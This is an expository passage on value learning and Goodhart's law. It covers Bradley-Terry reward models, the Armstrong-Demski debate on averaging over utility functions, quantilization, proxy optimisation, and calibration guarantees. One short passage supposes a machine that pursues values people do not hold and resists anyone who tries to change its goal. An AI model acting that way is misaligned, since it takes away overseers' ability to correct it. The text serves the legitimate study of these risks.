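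The proof is easier to understand with someone who is almost indifferent. If she chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time, a Boltzmann-rational learner infers that she slightly prefers it. An error of 0.2 percentage points in her observed behaviour would reverse that conclusion. If she really is almost indifferent, the mistake matters very little to her, and the distance exaggerates it by ignoring scale. But her behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so the same choices imply a preference of 0.004 points if $\beta = 1$ and 4 points if $\beta = 0.001$. Without a value for $\beta$, which determines how erratic her choices are, the learner cannot distinguish a trivial mistake from a serious one.

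The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they assume different classes. Hong and colleagues' bound needs a class in which behaviour responds clearly to every change in the reward, while the later theorem allows rewards whose differences barely affect behaviour. A designer who wants the optimistic result has to exclude such rewards in advance, and a person's true reward function may be among those excluded.

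### Training chatbots on human comparisons

Companies that train chatbots use a similar kind of inference. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to predict the choices. The scores then serve as the chatbot's rewards. The usual behavioural model for this comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that

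$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two actions and $\beta = 1$. It has consequences that a company could check. For example, if people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, then they must prefer A to C nine times out of ten, because the odds multiply.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise, but not for people who want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A company shows them every pair equally often. A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, and B always beats C. No set of scores reproduces these numbers, so the model is misspecified. The best-fitting scores put B first and predict that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

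More comparisons of the same kind won't correct this. The result also depends on which pairs the company shows. If it shows A with B and A with C but never B with C, the best-fitting scores put A first, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. B may be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the choice resulted from a false model and a sampling plan, not from anyone's decision to look for a compromise.

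Chatbots also learn from demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two realizability assumptions for this setting. One can assume that a known class contains the true reward function, which determines which answers are correct, or that a known class contains the demonstrator's policy, which determines which correct answer they write.

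The second assumption is much stronger. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method and wording, and predicting which one a particular student will write is far harder than recognising a correct one. Even with ten questions and three correct answers to each, a demonstrator who picks evenly among some of the correct answers could follow any of 7¹⁰ policies, or about 280 million, all optimal under the same reward function. Joshi and colleagues show that for demonstrators who are always right, a small class of rewards is a strictly weaker assumption than a small class of policies.

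The standard training method picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. It works well if the demonstrator's policy is in a small class, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail if only the reward function is in a small class. Suppose a learner considers two possible lists of the correct answers to a question. The false list has 100 answers and the true one has 101. Only one answer is on both lists, and the demonstrator always gives it. If the learner assumes that demonstrators pick evenly among correct answers, this answer has a probability of 1/100 under the false list and 1/101 under the true one, so the learner chooses the false list. Its answers are then correct 1 per cent of the time. As with Alice, the class contained the true reward function, but the learner was wrong about how people act on it.

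Joshi and colleagues offer a method that needs no model of how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Each candidate reward function starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the highest total weight from candidates that count it as correct. The learner is then shown a correct answer but is never told whether its own was right. It removes every candidate that counts the shown answer as wrong, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

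The doubling never increases the total weight, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's. The true reward function is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching $2^M$ after $M$ mistakes. That weight cannot exceed the number of candidates, so a learner with 1,000 candidates makes at most nine mistakes. A simple majority vote among the remaining candidates could make hundreds of mistakes.

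This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the premise that every demonstration is correct is a normative assumption. Joshi and colleagues extend the method to imperfect demonstrators, but guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as those demonstrators. The learner also doesn't have to identify the true reward function, since it can succeed with any answer that the leading candidates agree on. That is enough to answer the kinds of questions it trained on, but not to decide what people would want in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

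## Does spreading belief over many utility functions make strong optimisation safe?

A machine that learns values from behaviour may find several utility functions that fit the evidence equally well. It could give each a probability and choose the plan with the highest average score. In April 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that a machine that did this properly would avoid the failure that economists call Goodhart's law. By early June, Abram Demski had published his doubts in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The discussion that followed was about whether the machine's hypothesis class has to include the true utility function, and whether including it is enough.

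### Four ways for a measure to fail

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises the measure strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as Manheim and Garrabrant quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). (The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently, according to Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*.) Demski uses Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into four kinds:

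| Kind | Why the measure stops working | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It equals the goal plus noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | The top mark among 1,000 exam candidates usually overstates that candidate's ability |
| Extremal | It tracks the goal only within the usual range | Watering a plant helps until the roots rot |
| Causal | It goes together with the goal but doesn't cause it | Pushing a barometer's needle to "fair" doesn't bring sunshine |
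| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits it | Teachers whose pay depends on pass rates enter only their strongest pupils |

### Making uncertainty part of the goal

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point each turn. The shortest route runs over a baby. If the designer adds a 100-point penalty for that, the robot goes round the baby and crushes some vases. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem: after a designer penalises one bad plan, the next-best plan may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty.

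Armstrong proposes treating the baby as one example of the things people care about. If $U$ is the true utility function and $W$ is the designer's best attempt to write it down, the robot should pursue $V = W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ represents the ways $W$ might be wrong. The robot estimates from a few labelled objects that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each. Its best route then takes 9 turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

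Designers may also be overconfident. Suppose people would, in hindsight, value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, then raise it after some accidents to one in nine and then one in six, and stop there. A robot that notices this pattern can raise the estimate to one in three by itself. It then expects to lose 3.3 points per unknown object instead of 1.7, so a two-turn detour around one becomes worthwhile.

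Armstrong concludes that if we account properly for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". He adds that some human uncertainty may be impossible to include in $\Delta$, because nobody can yet imagine it. In the comments, Wei Dai gave the example of a $W$ that assigns zero value to some kind of computation that is actually terrible, when $\Delta$ includes no uncertainty about it. The machine then seems to have no way to deduce the mistake, like the doctor whose prior for measles was zero. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was "aspirational", and that his main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in certain circumstances.

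Armstrong also said that much of what he called uncertainty was fuzziness in human concepts, which no amount of knowledge would remove. Wei Dai objected that a machine might then use enormous resources on values people don't have, and resist anyone who tried to change its goal. If people could still switch it off, that ability would provide most of the safety. Armstrong thought the waste could be acceptable if it avoided the likely failure of maximising one wrong function.

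### Predictable disappointment

Demski once made a similar claim in *Robust Delegation*, part of the *Embedded Agency* series, where he wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He retracts this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* because Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully defeat even that kind.

Suppose a machine must choose among 1,000 plans. Their true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine's measurements add noise of the same size. The highest measurement will be about 4.6, but the true value of that plan will average only 2.3, because half of the variance in the measurements is noise. A Bayesian who knows how large the noise is halves every measurement, and the true value of the chosen plan then matches its estimate on average.

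Now suppose the noise has three times the variance the machine assumes. The best-looking plan has a measured value of about 6.5, so the machine estimates its true value at 3.2, but the true value averages 1.6. If the machine's class contains only the wrong noise level, it will keep overestimating by the same amount on average, however often it updates.

Demski's remedy is *calibration*. A learner is calibrated if, among all the cases where it states a given estimate, the average result approaches that estimate as it learns. Anyone who kept records would see that plans estimated at 3.2 deliver 1.6, and could halve the estimates again. As mentioned earlier, Demski wants this property guaranteed even without realizability. (Learners with such guarantees exist, as the next section explains.)

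One commenter asked why overestimates matter if the plan with the highest score is still the best one. Halving every estimate wouldn't change the ranking of these 1,000 plans, but it would show that a plan reliably worth 2 is better than any of them. Errors can also change the ranking if they affect some estimates more than others. In Demski's example, plans with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates and choose a plan estimated at about 0.989 instead.

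Calibration doesn't solve extremal Goodhart, because a learner can correct its estimates only for the kinds of plans it has often seen. Calibration also requires a record of how good the results were, and a machine that learns values from behaviour never observes how good they were directly.

### How an average can sacrifice the true goal

Demski starts from the intuition that if optimising a nearly right utility function is dangerous, optimising an average of such functions is dangerous too, because the average is just another nearly right function. The average may be closer to the truth, and it gives the machine some reason to hedge, but Demski thinks this incentive is weak.

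Suppose the class contains the true utility function, with probability $w$, and every candidate scores plans from 0 to 1. Plan A scores 0.7 on every candidate. Plan B scores 0 on the true one and 1 on all the others. Their expected scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.7 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } w \times 0 + (1-w) \times 1 = 1-w,$$

so the machine chooses B whenever $w$ is below 0.3. With ten equally probable candidates, B gets 0.9, and the machine picks the plan that is worthless by the only standard that matters. Realizability holds throughout this example. As Demski explains, the weight of a candidate determines the rate at which the machine trades it off against the others, and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it.

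If there is no compromise like plan A, the true function needs more weight. Demski's worst-case analysis gives a threshold of 1/2 for its weight $w$. The plan that is best for the true function scores 1 on it and, at worst, 0 on every other function, for an average of at least $w$. A plan that scores 0 on the true function has an average of at most $1-w$. If $w$ is above 1/2, the first average is always larger, so the machine can never choose a plan that is worthless by the true function, but it might if $w$ is below 1/2.

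Above the threshold, the guarantee is still modest. The chosen plan's average must be at least $w$, and the other candidates can contribute at most $1-w$, so its true score $u$ satisfies

$$w\,u + (1-w) \ge w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \ge 2 - \frac1w.$$

At a weight of 60 per cent, the true score is at least 0.33, and at 80 per cent it is at least 0.75. These figures depend on every candidate using the same scale from 0 to 1, because doubling a candidate's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight.

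Demski expects the real situation to be better than this. A utility function counts as plausible because it fits human intuitions or behaviour, so the plausible candidates should agree substantially with the true one. If every candidate were within 0.1 of the true function on every plan, the plan that maximised their average would have a true utility at most 0.2 below that of the best plan. But the candidates would also have to be close to the true function on plans unlike any in the machine's evidence, and evidence about familiar plans doesn't establish that.

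A different way of combining the candidates avoids plan B. Demski mentions a weighted product, in which each candidate's score $u_i$ is raised to the power of its weight:

$$\text{score}(x) = \prod_i u_i(x)^{w_i}$$

Plan A still gets 0.7, because the weights add up to one. Plan B gets 0, however small the true function's weight is, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

This protection also lets a mistaken candidate with a probability of one in a million block a plan that is excellent by every other standard, and the machine would instead choose a plan that scores 0.01 on everything. In a very large class, every plan may score 0 on some candidate, so that they all tie. The rule also protects a candidate only from a score of exactly 0. If plan B scored 0.01 on a true function with a weight of 5 per cent, its product would be 0.01 to the power 0.05, or 0.79, and it would beat plan A.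 The designer therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each candidate, a choice that doesn't affect how an average ranks the plans. Demski expected the rule to have problems, and mentioned it only to show that decision theory doesn't require a machine to sacrifice a candidate.

### Armstrong's three points

In the first comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realizability. He argues that defining people's values by a procedure automatically puts them in the class. This requires a class so large that we can be confident of having missed nothing. Demski, who said he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's idea, thought that reasoning without realizability would give a more robust procedure, partly because such a large class may be impractical and partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. A larger class also makes the weight problem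 worse. If the evidence cannot distinguish between 1,000 equally probable candidates, the true one has a weight of 0.001, far below either threshold.

In his second point, Armstrong responded to Demski's argument that the world is too complicated for any distribution a machine could use. He said that the machine doesn't need to foresee every future problem, and that it is enough to define values that would let it recognise a problem when one arises.

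Armstrong's third point is that the threshold of 1/2 assumes the true utility function rises roughly in proportion to the resources spent on it. If an outcome loses most of its value to people when any key ingredient is missing, a machine that accounts for this will avoid sacrificing any of those ingredients. He suggests modelling such values as a smoothed minimum, so that an outcome is about as good as its worst important feature.

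For example, suppose a machine can divide 12 units of resources among health, freedom, friendship and knowledge. Each candidate utility function equals the smaller of two of these features. The six possible pairs are equally probable, so the true one has a weight of 1/6. Putting 3 units into each feature gives every candidate a score of 3. Putting 6 units into each of two features gives one candidate a score of 6 and the other five a score of 0, for an average of 1. The even split has the highest average of any division, and it gives the true function half its maximum score even though that function's weight is only 1/6.

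If each candidate utility function instead valued a single feature in proportion to the resources spent on it, the machine would spend everything on the feature most likely to be the valued one. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers a similar case, in which a machine doesn't know which of several levers gives a reward and never sees the result. Pulling the lever most likely to give the reward every time then maximises expected value.

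Steep losses help only if the candidates include every feature that matters. If people also need privacy and no candidate mentions it, the machine devotes no resources to privacy, and the steep losses that protected the other features now make the outcome worthless. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a later post that defends averaging over utility functions, concedes that the problem will always remain if we miss key variables. Demski preferred not to rely on assumptions about resources. He suggested instead that because all the candidates generalise from the same data, it should be hard to satisfy some while completely failing others, but he doubted that this would be enough.

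Another commenter defended mixtures as a protection against causal Goodhart. A school can raise exam marks by drilling pupils on past papers, and attendance by fining their parents, but better teaching might raise both. If a machine is unsure which measure reflects the real cause, the plan that acts on that cause has the best chance of scoring well on all of them. Demski replied that uncertainty doesn't generally push a machine towards satisfying several goals at once. Suppose it gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples. If it can make an object that serves as both with 60 per cent of the efficiency of either, it will do so, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it expects from making only paperclips. At 40 per cent, it will make only paperclips or only staples. The commenter accepted this in general but thought that uncertainty about causes was a special case.

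### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

A commenter started a longer exchange by proposing that the machine should ask a human overseer whenever plausible utility functions disagree about a plan. Each answer would rule out some of these functions, until the rest agreed or no question could separate them. The machine would have a reason to ask because it would calculate that the answers were valuable for narrowing the set.

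We can calculate that value for plan B, which has an expected score of $1-w$. Suppose a question would reveal the true function, and some plan scores 1 on that function. Asking then raises the expected score to 1, so the answer is worth $w$. The less probable the machine considers the true function, the less expected score it will give up to discover its mistake. It will give up as much as 0.1 if the true function has a weight of 10 per cent, but only 0.001 if the weight is 0.1 per cent.

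The commenter's argument assumes that the true utility function gives bad plans very low scores. If it gave plan B a score of −10,000 instead of 0, even a weight of 0.1 per cent would bring the average down to about −9, and the machine would ask or choose something else. This protects people only if that candidate function measures how bad the plan is on the right scale, and observed choices often don't reveal the scale.

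Demski granted that uncertainty would lead the machine to investigate human preferences, but argued that further investigation eventually stops being worth the resources it uses. The machine cannot spend a whole galaxy's resources on ever finer details of those preferences, and there may be no available evidence that distinguishes the remaining utility functions. The machine will then optimise the mixture of those functions as hard as it can, which the investigation was supposed to prevent.

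The commenter was inclined to accept maximising the average at that point, but also suggested a more cautious rule that forbids any plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of scoring below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, this rule forbids plan B if the true function has a weight of 10 per cent, but permits it if the weight is 4 per cent. The commenter called the rule inelegant because the 5 per cent threshold and the minimum score are both arbitrary.

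They also disagreed about what the best plans would look like. The commenter expected familiar plans, which score well on many utility functions, and asked why a highly intelligent machine would have ruled out every hypothesis under which a strange plan scores badly. Demski answered that those hypotheses could still be in the class but "just happen to be out-voted." Candidate utility functions that fit the same evidence give similar scores to familiar plans but widely varying scores to unfamiliar ones. There are also far more unfamiliar plans, so a powerful search is likely to find one that scores extremely well on most candidates and terribly on a few.

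Demski warns that we cannot call this outcome improbable without assuming something about highly optimised plans. One simple assumption favours the commenter. Suppose that ten equally probable candidate utility functions all give the best familiar plan 0.7, and that each gives a million unfamiliar plans independent random scores between 0 and 1. The best unfamiliar plan will average about 0.89 across the ten candidates. If the true function is one of them, it will also give that plan about 0.89 on average, and less than 0.5 in under 1% of cases. If the true function is not among them and its scores are equally random, it will give the plan only 0.5 on average, so the familiar plan would have been better.

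In this case, realizability makes strong optimisation fairly safe. But it is optimistic to assume that the scores are independent. When goals compete for the same resources, a plan may score well on nine candidate utility functions by taking the resources needed to score well on the tenth, as plan B does.

### A condition weaker than realizability

The commenter also argued that the machine's class doesn't have to include people's actual preferences. It is enough that, for every plan those preferences would veto, some member of the class vetoes it too. Demski found the idea interesting and thought someone might be able to formalise it. If $V_{\text{true}}$ is the set of plans that people's actual preferences would veto, and $V_1$ to $V_n$ are the sets that the members would veto, the condition is

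$$V_{\text{true}} \subseteq V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_n.$$

The vetoes can come from different members of the class. Suppose people would reject any plan that ruins their health or their privacy. One member depends only on health and another only on privacy. Neither is the true utility function, but together they satisfy the condition. Realizability implies the condition, because the true function would supply every veto, but the condition doesn't imply realizability. The condition also makes sense for people who have no exact utility function, as long as they would definitely refuse some plans.

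A utility function gives only scores, so to use the condition, the designer must first define a veto, for example as any score below a chosen minimum. The machine must then reject any plan that even one function in the class vetoes, which maximising expected utility doesn't ensure. In the earlier example, the machine chose plan B even though the true function was in the class and gave B a score of 0.

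A class can also satisfy the condition trivially, if one member vetoes every plan. The machine would then be safe but useless, so the designer needs a second condition, that there is at least one good plan that no member vetoes. Enlarging the class makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder.

The veto condition is easier to satisfy than realizability. It is also somewhat easier to test, because people can say which plans they would refuse without writing down a utility function. Such tests can reveal a missing veto but can't rule one out. Suppose people examine 300 plans chosen at random and find none that they would refuse but every member would accept. They can then be 95 per cent confident that such plans make up less than 1 per cent of the total. But 1 per cent of a million plans is 10,000, and the machine searches for the highest score rather than choosing at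 random. A plan whose faults no member penalises is likely to score well.

The commenter, who also defended starting informally, suggested searching for missing vetoes and gave the example of a pet alien. Suppose its owner thinks of an unusual treat that several of their hypotheses predict the alien will love. Before offering it, the owner could try to add a hypothesis to the class that fits everything they have seen but predicts that the treat will kill the alien. But such a hypothesis exists for almost any untested treat, so the owner also has to judge which ones are plausible enough to count, or the alien would never get anything new.

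### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

For adversarial Goodhart, Demski looks to game theory, where choosing at random often helps. His example is *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed. The designer picks a fraction $q$ and a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. The machine ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution.

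Suppose that one action in 10,000 under the base distribution is a disaster that looks excellent. A machine that maximises its estimate may choose it with certainty. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent is at most 100 times as likely as the base distribution to choose any particular action, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 per cent. In general,

$$P(\text{disaster under the quantilizer}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,P(\text{disaster under the base distribution}).$$

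This limit holds even if the estimated utilities are completely wrong, so the true utility function doesn't have to be in the class. However, the base distribution must already be quite safe. The risk also grows with repetition. A machine that takes a 1 per cent risk of disaster 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Demski likes that greater certainty about the utility function justifies a smaller $q$, and so stronger optimisation. This suggests to him that representing uncertainty, however well one does it, justifies only a limited amount of optimisation. He also points out that, even without an actual adversary, a guarantee covering every possibility is like a strategy that works against any opponent.

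The commenter objected that if we ranked every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms, even the top 1 per cent would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that the base distribution covers actions, not arrangements of atoms. A robot acting at random sends random signals to its motors, which seldom transforms the planet. Sampling from such actions keeps the world familiar if the machine's own actions are the main thing that could make it unfamiliar. Demski conceded that this assumption isn't entirely reasonable.

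### A formal model of the dispute

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp studied this question. In the *AISC team report*, each action has a true utility $V$, and the machine observes a proxy $U = V + E$, where the error $E$ averages zero. For any action chosen in advance, the proxy equals the true utility on average. But choosing the action with the highest proxy favours positive errors, so that action's true utility is, on average, lower than its proxy. A machine with ideal beliefs can instead maximise the expected value of $V$ given $U$. The team shows that this estimate stays right on average even for the action that maximises it, so in that sense Bayesian reasoning defeats Goodhart's law.

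How much the correction matters depends on how often very large errors occur. The team tried a family of distributions with adjustable tails. In most cases, the expected true utility kept growing as the proxy grew, and it stopped only when extreme errors were common enough, and more common than extreme true values. In other examples, where some actions had much noisier proxies than others, the actions with the highest proxy values were worth little more than average, and the best choice was an action with a moderate proxy value.

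An example shows why. True utilities have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99 per cent of actions and 10 for the other 1 per cent. An action with a proxy of 3 is probably one of the reliable ones, and its expected true utility is 2.3. An action with a proxy of 8 is almost certainly one of the unreliable ones, and its expected true utility is only 0.08. A machine that knows about both types will choose the first action. If its hypothesis class contains only small errors, it will estimate the second action's true utility at 6.4 and choose that action instead.

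The team also concluded from its own simulation of safe and unsafe actions that wrong beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back. A machine with an approximate belief distribution maximises an estimate of the ideal expected utility, and that estimate is itself a proxy. The machine could assign probabilities to the ways its beliefs might be wrong, but those probabilities would be approximate too. The team still hoped that Bayesian reasoning would leave a smaller gap between the proxy and the truth. It also said it didn't know exactly what makes a belief distribution ideal, or whether each situation has only one.

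### When every candidate leaves something out

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Sven Neth, studies proxies that omit some of the features people value. It uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which improving any feature uses up limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could take resources from it to improve the proxy.

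Maximising a utility function that omits a valuable feature doesn't always make things worse. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising happiness alone leads to $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This raises true utility if the world starts with 2 of each, but lowers it if the world starts with 3 of each. Neth shows that the outcome is worse than the starting point if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

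Neth mostly leaves uncertainty out, but notes that the results still hold if each feature stands for its expected value. He adds that using a set of proxies doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may all omit the same feature. For example, if every utility function in the set leaves out beauty, their average does too.

His example also shows what happens when the true function is in the class. Suppose a machine gives probability $p$ to the true function, $x + y$, and the rest to the hypothesis that only happiness matters. It maximises $x + p\,y$. At the best point, an extra unit of resources must add the same amount whichever term it is spent on, which requires $2^y = p\,2^x$ unless beauty is already at zero.

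| Probability of the true function | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 5% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

If the world starts with 3 of each feature, for a true utility of 6, optimisation does no harm once the true function has a probability of 25 per cent. This is well below Demski's threshold of 1/2, because both candidates value happiness and adding beauty takes few resources when there is little of it. The table supports his expectation that overlap helps, and Armstrong's view that the shape of the utility function matters. But at 5 per cent, although realizability holds, the outcome is the same as if the true function were missing, because including it doesn't change what the machine does until its probability exceeds 1/19.

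Neth thinks a plausible approach is to optimise a proxy only until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This doesn't require a complete list of features or a probability for each candidate utility function, but someone has to notice the fall. Neth points out that this is hard when the harm appears late, affects something nobody can measure, or may have another cause. The machine must also let people switch it off.

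## Can guarantees be had without assuming the truth is in the class?

Demski wanted a learner whose estimates stay calibrated even when none of its hypotheses is true. Such learners exist, and theorists have proved several other guarantees that don't require realizability. Most of them compare the learner with something weaker than the truth, such as the best hypothesis in its class, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still do badly.

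### Competing with the best hypothesis

The engineer with 1,000 spam rules relied on the simplest of these, the agnostic guarantee. For a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the learner must return a rule $\hat h$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$\text{err}(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{err}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

This has to hold for every distribution that might produce the labelled examples.

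The recipe from Hopkins and colleagues showed that any class of yes-or-no rules that is learnable under realizability is also learnable in this agnostic sense. Earlier proofs relied on *uniform convergence*, which means that a large enough sample gives an accurate error rate for every rule in the class at once. Uniform convergence fails in many other kinds of learning, yet some version of the equivalence nearly always holds, because the recipe needs accurate error rates only for its own list of candidates. That list is finite because a sample of $n$ unlabelled examples has at most $2^n$ possible labellings. The equivalence can fail for numerical labels, but Hopkins and colleagues also prove that it holds for two broad families of error measure if the class is still learnable after rounding the labels to a finite set of values.

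The agnostic guarantee still assumes that the examples come independently from one distribution. A guarantee about *regret* drops that assumption too. Here, regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best hypothesis in its class, on whatever sequence arrives. (The $\ln(1/w)$ limit is a regret guarantee for log loss.)

A learner that answers yes or no by a fixed rule can have very high regret. If an opponent always makes the opposite answer correct, the learner is wrong in all $T$ rounds, while at least one of "always yes" and "always no" is right at least half the time. The learner can avoid this by answering partly at random, provided that the opponent cannot foresee the random choice.

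One way to do this is to give each of $N$ hypotheses a weight of 1 and multiply the weight by $e^{-\eta}$ whenever that hypothesis is wrong. In each round the learner follows a hypothesis picked at random in proportion to the weights. Let $L$ be the learner's expected number of mistakes and $L^*$ the number made by the best hypothesis. The total weight at the end is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, since that is the weight of the best hypothesis alone. A standard inequality shows that it is also at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, because every round in which the learner is likely to be wrong removes a lot of weight. Combining the two and choosing the best $\eta$ gives

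$$L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner makes at most about 186 more mistakes than the best hypothesis in 10,000 rounds, and at most about 1,860 more in a million rounds, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the million. But if the best hypothesis is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the learner may be wrong about that often too.

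### When actions change what happens next

These comparisons make sense because the learner's answers don't alter the rest of the sequence. Suppose instead that a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, with the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector. If it always defects, it gets 5 points once and 1 point 99 times, or 104. No fixed action would have earned more against the moves its opponent actually made, so its regret is zero. But always cooperating would have earned 300 points, because tit for tat would then have cooperated in every round.

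We could instead compare the learner's reward with what each policy would have earned if it had been followed from the start. No learner can guarantee low regret in this sense in every environment. For example, a learner might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to nothing. Whichever door it chooses, there is an environment in which the reward was behind the other one.

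Researchers therefore often let the learner start again many times. Li studies *agnostic policy learning*, in which the learner must find a policy $\hat\pi$ whose average reward $V$ is nearly as high as that of the best policy in a class $\Pi$:

$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi} - \varepsilon.$$

Restarting keeps mistakes from being permanent, but the learner can still need a very large number of samples. With $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $|\mathcal{X}|$ states, some policy classes require a number of samples at least proportional to $\min\{A^H, |\Pi|, |\mathcal{X}|A\}/\varepsilon^2$. When all three terms in the minimum are large, the learner can do little better than try the policies one by one.

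Li's blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives the standard example, a tree in which the learner turns left or right at each step and only one final branch has a reward. With 30 steps there are about a billion sequences of turns, and a learner that tries them one at a time needs over 500 million attempts on average. An engineer choosing among a billion spam rules would need only about 490,000 labelled messages for an agnostic guarantee with the same margins as before, because the engineer can check every rule against each message, while the learner finds out only about the sequence it tried.

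The class in this example contains the best policy, so the difficulty comes from exploration, not from a missing truth. Li's results on imitation learning separate these two difficulties. In that setting, the learner can ask an expert how good each action is in a given state. If the expert's policy is in the class, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and modestly with the numbers of actions and steps. If it isn't, the learner may need a number of questions proportional to the *spanning capacity*, a worst-case measure of how many different situations the policies could lead to. The spanning capacity is about a billion for the sequences of turns in the tree.

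Realizability can also help without an expert, if the class contains a true model of the whole environment. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes methods for this case whose sample requirements grow with the logarithm of the number of models, provided that the policies don't spread their visits over too many different states. Less is clear when we assume only that the policy class contains the best policy. Li proves that a fully agnostic learner cannot learn efficiently even if it can start from a well-chosen spread of states. It is an open problem whether having the best policy in the class would make efficient learning possible in that setting.

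The gap appears even in a *bandit* problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees only the result of that pick. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that agnostic regret in bandits grows with the square root of the number of policies, whereas the earlier formula had the square root of that number's logarithm. They call the situation hopeless for large finite classes, and there are impossibility proofs for infinite ones.

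### Calibration without a true hypothesis

Calibration compares a forecaster only with its own record. A forecaster that uses a fixed rule to give a definite probability cannot be calibrated on every sequence, for the same reason that no predictor can learn the sequence $x$ constructed earlier. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or less and stays dry otherwise. Then every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

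In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The following scheme is close to the one in a simpler proof that Foster published a year later. The forecaster divides the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into ten equal bands and always forecasts the middle of a band. It chooses a band it has never used, or one where the share of rainy days, among the days it forecast that band, lies inside the band. If no such band exists, every band has had too much rain or too little. The lowest band cannot have had too little and the highest cannot have had too much, so some two neighbouring bands must exist where the lower has had too much and the upper too little. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

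Let $b$ be the boundary between the two bands. The lower band's excess $E$ is its number of rainy days minus $b$ times its number of days. The upper band's shortfall $S$ is $b$ times its number of days minus its number of rainy days. The forecaster picks the lower band with probability $S/(E+S)$. If it rains, the excess grows if the lower band was picked, and the shortfall shrinks if the upper band was picked. With these odds, the two effects on $E^2 + S^2$ cancel on average, apart from a remainder of at most 1. The same is true if it stays dry. After $T$ days, the squared errors of all ten bands therefore add up to at most $T$ on average, and the errors to at most $\sqrt{10T}$. Over 100,000 days, the errors total at most 1,000 on average, or one percentage point per day beyond the edges of the bands.

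The weather can depend on all past forecasts and on the forecaster's method, but not on the forecaster's random choice today. If traders respond to a published forecast of share prices, this condition fails.

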